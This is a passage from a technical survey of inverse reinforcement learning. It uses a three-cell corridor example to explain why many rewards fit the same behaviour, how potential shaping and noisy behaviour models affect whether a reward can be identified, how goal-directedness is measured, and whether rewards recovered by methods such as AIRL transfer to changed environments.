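| Rewards allowed | Policies that are optimal for at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 in one cell, 0 in the others | 4 of 8 |
| Any reward on the cells, except the same in all three | 6 of 8 |
| Any reward on cells and presses | 8 of 8 |

One of the two policies missing from the middle row presses right in A, left in B and right in C. For these presses to be optimal, B must be worth at least as much as A, A at least as much as C, and C at least as much as B. All three values are then equal, and so are the three rewards.

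Half of the corridor's policies fit some single-goal reward, so finding that "always press right" fits one provides only one bit of evidence. On the grid, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, the 10,000 single-goal rewards account for at most 10,000 of the 2^20,000 possible tables, so a table filled in by coin tosses would match one of these with a probability of about 2^−19,987. A compact reward is evidence about an agent only when, as here, it is much simpler than the behaviour it reproduces. Even then, simplicity cannot separate an agent's goals from its biases when the behavioural model is also unknown.

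### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar distinction without measuring description length. An observer takes the intentional stance towards a thing by treating it as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires guide its actions, and takes the physical stance by using physics to predict what it will do. Dennett considered the intentional stance justified when it helps to predict the thing's behaviour.

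*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the two stances into competing hypotheses. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent consists of a goal and a planner. The paper uses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description that predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

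In the formal version, the observer first gives the agent and device hypotheses a probability of one half each, then updates these with Bayes' theorem while watching the behaviour. Within each class, a description of ℓ bits can receive a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves the weight. Orseau and colleagues used a simpler set-up for their experiments, in which a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on the kind of cell in front of it and on its own last move. This gives 24 situations, and specifying the move in all of them takes 48 bits. An agent heads for one of the four balloons, which takes two bits to specify, and sometimes makes a wrong move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under each hypothesis. A lower value means a better fit, and a difference of 2.3 means odds of ten to one.

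| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A simple reflex predicts the path of the triangle in the second row far better than any of the four goals does, though an onlooker might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The fourth row shows that a triangle can be quite clumsy and still count as an agent. Another triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. The description of its path has length 64.5 if the triangle is treated as a device, 92.1 if it is treated as an agent with one fixed goal, and 30.3 if the agent may occasionally change goals. Allowing those changes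 therefore reverses the verdict from device to agent. Because the verdict depends on which goals the observer thought to include, a triangle heading for an unmarked corner, which is not among the four goals, would presumably also be classed as a device until that corner was added.

A goal combined with a planner is a program that turns inputs into outputs, so it is also a device. If only length matters, the shortest device description can therefore exceed the shortest agent description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time, which weakens this equivalence. But agents are not penalised for planning time, so if a goal can represent any device, everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they count the length of the goal twice. This is a reasonable fix, though the theory doesn't require the factor to be two.

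### How much a goal helps to predict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dropped the competing device and asked how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes the soft-optimal policy for a given reward, tunes its reliability β (here a higher β means fewer mistakes) to fit the agent as well as possible, and computes

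the expected sum, over all decisions, of log π_β(a | s) − log(1/number of actions)

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Knowing the goal shortens an observer's description of the behaviour by 0.28 bits per choice for the first mouse and 1 bit for the second. Doubling the reward leaves the score unchanged, and a reward that the agent cannot influence always scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because such consistent avoidance is not random either.

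When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of rewards for the one with the highest score. If that class included the restating reward, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. They exclude it by letting the reward depend only on chosen variables such as the states, and never on the actions, as in the middle row of the corridor table. They mention a penalty on complicated rewards as an alternative. Without either restriction, a language model would get the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the text it produces.

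One test of the measure used a small grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. An optimal agent heading for a single goal square scored 37.8 on the environment's own reward. With three goal squares, the score fell to 16.8, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of intent. But the best reward a neural network could find for the three-square case still scored about 34, because the agent always made for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those alone. The reward it found therefore described a narrower goal than the one for which the policy was optimal.

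The agent's mistakes also affect the score. When the agent moved at random on one step in ten, its score on the environment's own reward was only 2.4, while the neural network's reward scored 26.1. This is probably because a soft-optimal agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, whereas these random moves happened regardless of the cliff.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such score measures an objective property. If the maze has no cheese, they argue, every path is equally good for a cheese-seeker, and wandering looks the same as searching. They also ask how an observer could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

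Description length partly answers this. The extra clause about time takes more bits to describe, so if it does not improve the predictions, the shorter goal is preferred. Description length cannot help when the two goals differ only in situations that nobody has observed. The number of bits also depends on the description language. The figure of 14 bits for a goal assumes a code in which cells have names, and a code built around reflexes would give different lengths. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, calling their definition relative and the resulting probability subjective.

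Later work on language models has tried to separate a system's goals from its abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates a system's abilities in controlled tests, computes the best behaviour those abilities allow, and compares it with what the system does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that goal-directedness measured this way is distinct from performance and generalises across tasks. It adds a search inside the model for representations related to the goal, because behaviour identifies a goal only under assumptions that language models are unlikely to meet.

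### Tasks that no reward expresses

Some behaviour has a short description that is not a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one version, they define a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse. They prove that no such reward exists for some tasks.

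One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. In the corridor version, the two acceptable policies are always going left and always going right. If both are optimal from every cell, then left and right are equally good in every cell, so a policy that mixes them is optimal too. A reward can favour always going left or always going right, but it cannot express the rule that the agent should pick a direction and keep to it. The restating reward still exists for any single policy. The problem arises when several policies are acceptable but their mixtures are not.

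Such tasks are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they found some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the policies within a set differed more. They also give an efficient test, a linear programme that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Like Ng and Russell's condition, the test compares each acceptable policy with those that differ from it in one action.

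*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) had already described another kind of case, in which the aim is to maximise the chance of never entering a bad state. Suppose one route has a 30 per cent chance of ten visits to that state, while another has a 50 per cent chance of a single visit. The first route is better for this aim, but a fixed penalty per visit favours the second, because it averages half a visit instead of three.

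A reward that depends on the agent's history can express more than one that depends only on its current state. A guard who patrols from cell A through B to C and back has to move right in B on the way out and left on the way home. If the reward depends only on the current cell, some policy that ignores the past does at least as well as this patrol. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers history-dependent rewards called reward machines. A reward machine has a few internal nodes, moves between them as the agent passes labelled states, and gives a reward that depends on the current node. Two nodes are enough for the guard, one for "C next" and one for "A next".

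Several reward machines can explain the same behaviour. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) defines the minimal machine as the one with the fewest nodes.

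## Why do many rewards explain the same behaviour?

An observer who knows what an agent does in every state, and is right about how it chooses, may still be unable to tell which reward it is maximising. The feasible set is the set of all rewards that fit the policy under the assumed behavioural model. If it has more than one member, the reward is only partially identifiable. Watching the agent for longer in the same environment cannot narrow this set, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

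Let x, y and z be the rewards in A, B and C of the corridor. The feasible set for a perfect maximiser that always presses right contains every reward with z ≥ y and x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z. This includes food in C, (0, 0, 1), a draught in A, (−1, 0, 0), and the reward of a mouse that likes A nearly as much as C, (0.9, 0, 1).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the feasible set geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, and the points of all policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's return is the sum of its coordinates weighted by the rewards, so each reward corresponds to a direction, and the optimal policy is the farthest point in that direction. A policy that has one action per state is a corner of the solid. A corner is the farthest point for a cone of directions,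 just as the north-east corner of a square room is the farthest point in every direction between north and east.

### Zero, scale and constants

If an agent is assumed to maximise its reward perfectly, the zero reward belongs to every feasible set, because all behaviour is equally good under it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can rule it out. An agent with zero reward may behave exactly like an agent with a different reward, so a method guaranteed to identify the zero reward would sometimes mistake other rewards for it. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward only when the agent's reward is not constant.

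A noisy model of behaviour often lets us rule out the zero reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other researchers often cite constant rewards as though they made every version of the problem hopeless. A soft-optimal agent with a constant reward can gain only by acting randomly, so in the corridor it presses left and right equally often. If a soft-optimal mouse presses right in C 74 per cent of the time, its reward is not constant.

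Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding a constant c to the reward of every step, also leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the dynamics. The first change multiplies every return by that number. The second adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, which is 10c in the corridor. The argument about constants applies to runs that never end. If the agent could end a run, a positive c would give it a reason to keep going.

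Amin and Singh compare a change of scale to counting in cents instead of dollars. To put rewards in a standard form, they subtract the lowest reward from each one and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two rewards on states have the same standard form exactly when they produce the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. They call this ambiguity, together with the zero reward, representational. It is harmless for predicting the behaviour of a perfect maximiser.

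The other kind, experimental ambiguity, arises when rewards with different standard forms explain the same behaviour in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent on a grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also have a weaker preference for a square y and pass through y whenever that does not lengthen the path. An observer can distinguish these explanations by watching the agent with the walls in different places.

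In the corridor, the standard form reduces the feasible set, apart from the zero reward, to two line segments:

- (x, 0, 1), with x anywhere from 0 to 0.9
- (0, y, 1), with y anywhere from 0 to 1

The natural guess, (0, 0, 1), is the point where they meet. The draught, which becomes (0, 1, 1), is at one end, and the mouse that likes A nearly as much as C is at the other. Choosing units has reduced the three unknown numbers to one. The remaining ambiguity is experimental.

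Whether the scale of a reward affects behaviour depends on the behavioural model. Under the softmax rule with α at 1, doubling the reward for food raises the probability of pressing right in C from 0.71 to 0.86. An observer can therefore work out the scale, but only if they know α. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a mouse wants the food twice as much or has an α twice as large, and so chooses more reliably.

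### Potential shaping

If the reward can depend on the action and the next state as well as the present state, there is a further ambiguity. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward of each step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms, with their discounts, are

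[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The potentials between the first and last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded. The new return is therefore the old return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so the return of every policy changes by the same amount. The proof does not depend on the dynamics, so the result holds for any dynamics.

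An agent gains nothing by going round in circles to collect shaping rewards, because their discounted total is the same for every path from the same start. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the steps of a loop can all carry positive shaping rewards. For example, a potential of −10 in every cell adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward of every step, and 10 to every return. Adding a constant to every reward is therefore a special case of potential shaping.

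Ng, Harada and Russell proved the theorem in 1999, along with a converse. Apart from changes of scale and constants, potential shaping is the only way to add to the reward of each transition and be sure of preserving the optimal policies without knowing the dynamics or the original reward. Engineers use it to give a program hints while it learns, without changing what it should eventually do. An observer who sees only the finished policy cannot tell which hints, if any, the reward contained.

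This ambiguity remains even when the agent's choices are noisy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping lowers the soft value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). A soft-optimal policy depends only on the differences between those values, so it stays the same.

The corridor's rewards have so far depended only on the current cell, so potential shaping can do no more than add a constant to them. For the reward in A to remain the same for both presses, the cells they lead to, A and B, must have equal potentials. In B, the same requirement makes the potentials of A and C equal, so all three cells have the same potential. Shaping therefore doesn't explain the ambiguity between food and draught, which arises because a perfect maximiser's choices show which press is better but not by how much.

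### Rewards for things that never happen

If a fourth cell lay out of reach behind the corridor's right-hand wall, its reward could be any number without affecting the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate remove unreachable states before their analysis. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour keep them and prove that, for soft-optimal agents with a fixed number of steps, two rewards produce the same trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to state-action pairs that are never reached.

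A perfect maximiser may also avoid states it could reach. Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set using only the states the agent visits from its starting point. Suppose the observer sees the agent start in C and press right forever, but never sees it placed in A or B. The reward (1.05, 0, 1) now fits, although A is the best cell. To reach A, the agent would have to spend a step in B, where it earns nothing, and its total would be about 9.5, compared with 10 for staying in C. Seeing the agent press right when placed in A would rule out this reward, because an agent maximising it would stay in A.

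Random transitions add another ambiguity. Suppose the floor is slippery, and pressing right in B takes the agent to C nine times in ten and to A otherwise. A reward of 1 for arriving in C is worth 0.9 per press on average. A reward of 9 for slipping into A, with nothing for arriving in C, is worth the same. An agent that maximises its expected return behaves identically under both rewards, although the first suggests that its goal is to reach C and the second that its goal is to slip into A. Skalse and Abate use the term S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state, for moving reward between the possible next states while keeping its expected value the same. If a transition has probability zero, its reward can be anything, such as a million for jumping directly from A to C.

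Earlier analyses missed this ambiguity because they let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and the action. A reward that also depends on the next state can always be averaged over next states to give one that depends only on the state and action, and every policy keeps the same expected return. Skalse and Abate stress that this equivalence holds only for the dynamics used to compute the average.

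Kim and colleagues show that when the dynamics are deterministic, an observer can work out from a soft-optimal policy how much more or less total reward each path has than the others from the same start. In the two-press corridor, the path to C was 12 times as likely as each of the other paths, so its total reward must be greater by log 12, or about 2.48. Whether the observer can also work out the rewards of single steps depends on how varied the possible paths are.

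With random dynamics, even the total rewards may remain unknown. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and one state gives a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent cannot visit that state more often, so it acts at random, just as it would if all the rewards were equal.

### Every reward behind a noisy policy

For soft-optimal agents, a single formula gives the whole feasible set. A soft-optimal agent chooses action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where β is the weight on its bonus for randomness. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

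β log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

and therefore

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where E averages over the next state. The observer knows everything on the right except V, which gives the value of each state to the agent. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any function V will do. For each choice of V, exactly one reward makes π the soft-optimal policy with V as its value.

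To check this, put the reward back into the action values. They become Q(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s). The soft-optimal equation then gives the value of the state as

β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β) = V(s) + β log Σ_a π(a | s) = V(s)

because the probabilities add up to one. The assumed values are therefore the right ones for this reward, whatever they were.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. A reward for the corridor has six numbers, one for each press in each cell. The policy gives three constraints, the probabilities of pressing right in A, B and C. This leaves three numbers free, one for each cell. In general, one number is free for each state.

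The simplest choice is V = 0, which leaves β log π(a | s), the reward that restates a noisy policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call it myopic, because every state has a value of zero and the agent can choose each action for its immediate reward alone. They also prove that fitting a reward of this form is equivalent to behavioural cloning. For the soft-optimal mouse with food in C and β at 1, setting V to about 11.1, 11.9 and 13.1 in A, B and C recovers the reward (0, 0, 1). The behaviour is therefore consistent both with a mouse that looks ahead to the food and with one that never looks ahead and slightly prefers pressing right.

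If the observer insists that the reward depends only on the cell, the ambiguity almost disappears. Both presses in a cell must then have the same reward, so the formula gives

β log(π(right | s)/π(left | s)) = γ(V(cell to the right) − V(cell to the left))

where an end cell counts as its own neighbour on the side of the wall. The mouse presses right with probability 0.67 in A and 0.74 in C. These probabilities imply that B is worth about 0.79 more than A, and C about 1.14 more than B. The observer now knows V up to a constant, and the formula returns (0, 0, 1) plus a constant. For a perfect maximiser, the same restriction on rewards still left the two line segments.

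A known deadline can also help if the reward stays the same from one step to the next. On the last step there is no future to consider, so the agent's choices reflect only the immediate rewards. Comparing them with earlier choices shows how much the future mattered. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies the reward. If the reward may change at every step, many rewards again explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the formula for that case, with a separate function V for each step, and narrows the candidates by looking for rewards with a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries.

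### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate work out the ambiguity for all three standard behavioural models. Their results can be put in the same form as the formula above:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + d(s, a)

Here r is the reward averaged over the next state, so every model still allows S′-redistribution. V can be any function of the state. The models differ in the last term, d.

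| Behavioural model | d(s, a) | What all the feasible rewards share |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 for the best actions, any negative number for the others | The best actions in each state |
| Softmax over optimal action values | (log π(a \| s) − log π(likeliest action \| s))/α | The ranking of all policies |
| Soft-optimal | β log π(a \| s) | The ranking of all policies |

Because V is unrestricted, the feasible set is unbounded under all three models, as Lazzati and Metelli also note. But the two noisy models determine d completely if the observer knows α or β. A noisy agent makes worse mistakes less often, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that action is. A perfect maximiser makes no mistakes, so its behaviour doesn't contain this information.

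For example, the rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) both make pressing right everywhere the only optimal policy, but they rank inferior policies differently. Suppose the agent starts in A. Under the first reward, staying there earns 0 and moving back and forth between A and B earns about 2.4. Under the second, staying earns 5 and moving back and forth earns about 2.6. An observer who watches a perfect maximiser cannot tell which ranking is right. Skalse and Abate prove that such a difference in ranking is possible in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

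The table's first row assumes that the observer sees all the best actions in each state, including ties. Under that assumption, a draught in A cannot explain an agent that only ever presses right, because in C both presses avoid the draught equally well and the observer would see both. If the agent may choose any one of its tied actions, a draught in A can explain this behaviour, and an apprentice that infers the draught can do badly even in the same corridor. Starting in C, it might avoid the draught by moving back and forth between B and C forever, which would earn about 5.3 instead of 10 if the true reward was food in C. Skalse and Abate prove that when the observed agent may leave out some of its best actions, its behaviour does not always determine even the set of optimal policies.

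The formula also excludes some rewards that may look reasonable. Positive rewards for the observed actions and zero for the others do not always explain a perfect maximiser's behaviour, although Cao and colleagues suggest that any such rewards would. If the agent gets 100 for pressing right in A, 1 for pressing right in B or C, and nothing for pressing left, it will press left in B to go back to A and collect the 100 again.

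Skalse and Abate say the ambiguity of the standard models is not a problem if the recovered reward is used only in the environment where it was inferred, the behavioural model is correct and, when the agent is a perfect maximiser, the observer sees all the best actions. Under those conditions, planning with any feasible reward produces a policy that is optimal for the true reward. The ambiguity is more serious for someone who wants to know the agent's goals.

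### A reward with no destination

Take the natural guess for the corridor, 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, and shape it with its own optimal values as potentials: 8.1 in A, 9 in B and 10 in C. Pressing left in C, for example, earns 1 and leads to B, so its new reward is 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9. The full table is:

| Cell | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.81 | 0 |
| B | −1.71 | 0 |
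| C | −0.90 | 0 |

An agent with this reward always presses right, because every left press has a negative reward and every right press has a reward of zero. The table therefore explains the behaviour perfectly, but every cell now has an optimal value of zero, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer C to any other cell. Its only motive is to avoid the penalty for pressing left, which is largest in B.

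A noisy agent would not help the observer decide between this table and food in C. Under either noisy model, the two rewards produce exactly the same probabilities when α or β is the same.

Skalse and Abate use the same construction to compare rewards. They choose a policy, compute its values under each reward, and shape each reward by those values, averaging over the next state. Two rewards then give the same table exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. With the policy of always pressing right, the reward for right is always zero, and three of the corridor's rewards give these numbers for left:

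| Original reward on the cells | Left in A | Left in B | Left in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food in C: (0, 0, 1) | −0.81 | −1.71 | −0.90 |
| Draught in A: (−1, 0, 0) | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Likes A nearly as much as C: (0.9, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The rows differ, so potential shaping cannot turn one of these rewards into another, and an analyst could tell all three apart from a noisy agent's mistakes. Under the softmax rule, for example, the mouse avoiding a draught would press left in C half the time. But food in C and its shaped table produce the same behaviour at every noise level. To choose between them, the analyst has to add an assumption, such as that rewards depend only on the cell or that the shorter description is more likely to be right.

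Potential shaping does not fit neatly into either of Amin and Singh's two kinds of ambiguity, which they defined for rewards on states. If the shaping term is recalculated from the next cell at each step, it leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays at 0.9. But the table above is a fixed list of penalties for pressing left, and it is equivalent to a reward for food in C only in this corridor. If someone changed where the presses lead, an agent with this table would still avoid pressing left, even if left now led to the food.

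## Does a recovered reward predict behaviour when the environment changes?

Ng and Russell expected a reward to be more robust and transferable than a policy. A policy specifies actions that suited one environment, whereas a reward that depends only on states can be used to compute new actions when the dynamics change. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of using demonstrations from drivers on a closed test track to guide a car through city streets. A car that copied their steering would reproduce the bends of the track, but one that planned with their reward should, ideally, steer as the same drivers would in the city.

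Using a recovered reward to predict behaviour in a changed environment assumes that the agent keeps the same reward and replans. An agent that presses right only out of habit will keep pressing right, and a copied policy predicts that better than a reward does.

### Two changes to the corridor

Suppose an observer has seen an agent press right everywhere in the corridor and assumes that it maximises reward perfectly. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) all fit this behaviour. The shaped table derived from food in C also fits it, giving zero reward for pressing right and a penalty for pressing left.

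Now someone puts the agent in A and swaps the controls, so that pressing right moves it left and pressing left moves it right. Or someone leaves the controls alone and builds a wall between B and C. The agent then ends up in these cells:

| What the observer carries over | Controls swapped | Wall between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, always press right | A | B |
| Reward (0, 0, 1) | C | A or B, equally good |
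| Reward (0.5, 0, 1) | C | A |
| Reward (0, 0.5, 1) | C | B |
| Penalties for pressing left | A | B |

With the controls swapped, the agent can still follow every path it could before, using different presses. Going to C therefore remains optimal under every cell-based reward that fitted the original behaviour. If the true reward is food in C, an agent that replans with one of these rewards earns 8.1 from A, while the copied policy earns nothing. An agent that replans with the penalties for pressing left does no better than the copied policy, because those penalties are attached to the presses and not to the cells they lead to.

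The wall takes away the agent's first choice, so what the agent does next depends on whether it prefers A or B. Its behaviour in the open corridor fits either preference. Similarly, someone who sees a colleague walk to the same café every day can predict her detour when roadworks block the street, but not where she will go if the café closes.

Recovering the wrong reward can now make an apprentice perform badly. If the true reward is (0.5, 0, 1) and the observer recovers (0, 0.5, 1), the apprentice leaves A at once and earns 0.5 in total, when it could have earned 5 by staying. If the true and recovered rewards are swapped, the apprentice stays in A and earns nothing, while a copied policy would have gone to B and earned 4.5. Copying a policy can therefore work better than optimising a reward learned in one environment. Whether a reward transfers depends on which member of the feasible set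 the method returned and on what changed in the environment.

### Learning a reward that does not depend on the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to avoid rewards like the table of penalties. They call a recovered reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. Their method, usually shortened to AIRL, trains two models against each other. One is a policy. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy:

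D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

The algorithm adjusts f to tell the two sources apart and then trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D). This equals f − log π(a | s), which is f plus a bonus for randomness. Training ends when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator's best output is ½ everywhere, so exp(f) equals π(a | s).

If f can be any function of the state and action, the result is log π(a | s), the reward that restates a noisy policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

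f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the state and is the recovered reward. The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb any shaping that would otherwise end up in g. If the dynamics are deterministic, the expert is soft-optimal, and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the state's soft value plus a constant.

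When the food is in C, the soft-optimal mouse in C presses right 74 per cent of the time. For that press, f is log 0.74, or about −0.3. The soft value of C is about 13.1, so h contributes 0.9 × 13.1 − 13.1, or about −1.3. Subtracting this from f leaves 1 for g(C), which is the true reward.

The proof also needs a condition on the dynamics called decomposability, which requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two, and links chain together. The corridor meets this condition because A leads to A or B, and B leads to A or C. A ring of four cells, where each press moves the agent one cell round, does not. The agent alternates between odd and even cells whatever it does, so an extra reward on the odd cells has no effect on its behaviour. If the agent could later stand still, that extra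 reward would affect its behaviour.

When the dynamics are random, decomposability does not guarantee that an observer can recover the reward. In Kim and colleagues' example, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. Every state is linked to every other, but no observer can recover the reward.

Whether a recovered reward predicts behaviour in a changed environment also depends a good deal on the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal. The three rewards in the corridor table all depend only on the cell, yet they give different predictions about the wall. A noisy agent's mistakes would distinguish them. With β at 1, an agent with reward (0, 0.5, 1) presses right in C about 66 per cent of the time instead of 74, and one with reward (0.5, 0, 1) presses right in A about 52 per cent of the time instead of 67.

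Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This needs a qualification, because potential shaping recalculated from the actual next state is also harmless under any dynamics.

### Mazes, ants and a lunar lander

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which one state carried all the reward. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant, and after the researchers drew new dynamics, planning with the recovered reward gave optimal behaviour. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

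In a second experiment, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. During training, a wall forced it to go round on the left. The wall was then moved, so the point had to go round on the right. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the target consistently. The methods with action-dependent rewards had learned to reward the old path, which the wall now blocked.

A third test changed the agent's body. The expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8, and an earlier adversarial method for learning rewards scored about −44. With the reward from state-only AIRL, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. Training on the true reward with the same algorithm gave 315.5. The recovered reward transferred well enough to produce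 a new gait, but the ant scored only about two fifths as much as it did with the true reward.

Restricting the reward to states lowered performance in the original environments. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only one. A state-only reward cannot penalise effort, for example, because effort is a property of the action.

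*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports a more recent test in LunarLander, a game in which a program lands a small spacecraft. A reward learned in still air also produced a policy that landed well in random wind. This is encouraging, but wind is a milder change than a wall in the corridor, because the landing site stays in place and the engines work as before.

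### Arguments over the AIRL guarantee

Several later groups found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the method and attribute much of the poor transfer to the algorithm that trains its policy. Some of these groups had replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic, which learns faster and adds a bonus for randomness to the objective. Zhang and colleagues show that with this replacement the recovered reward contains an extra term, the expected value of log π at the next step, which depends on the expert's policy and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm without the randomness bonus, and using soft actor-critic only afterwards, to train a policy in the new environment.

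They also propose a new condition to replace decomposability. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its optimal policy, and |S| the number of states. They require that

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

with the discount factor close to one. Their example of a case that passes the old condition and fails the new one has three states. From the middle state the agent moves to each of the three with probability one third, and it never leaves either of the others. All three states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

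Nobody can check the rank condition when the dynamics are unknown, but Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it nearly always holds. They treat the transition probabilities as random draws and prove that, as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value at zero while all the others stay close to one. They conclude that the limits on transfer come from the training algorithm, not the AIRL framework.

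That conclusion is too strong. Kim and colleagues' uniformly random environment also satisfies the rank condition, yet its reward cannot be recovered. The condition describes where the agent goes under one policy, but information about the reward comes from comparing actions, and there is none if all actions have the same effect. The practical advice about training algorithms does not depend on the theorem, and the researchers report that following it improved transfer considerably.

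*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the earlier guarantees assume full access to the expert's policy, while in practice an observer has a finite set of demonstrations. Those guarantees cover two ways to recover a transferable reward: restricting the class of rewards, as AIRL does, or observing experts with the same reward under different dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the second and choose the dynamics to need fewer demonstrations.

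### How badly transfer can fail

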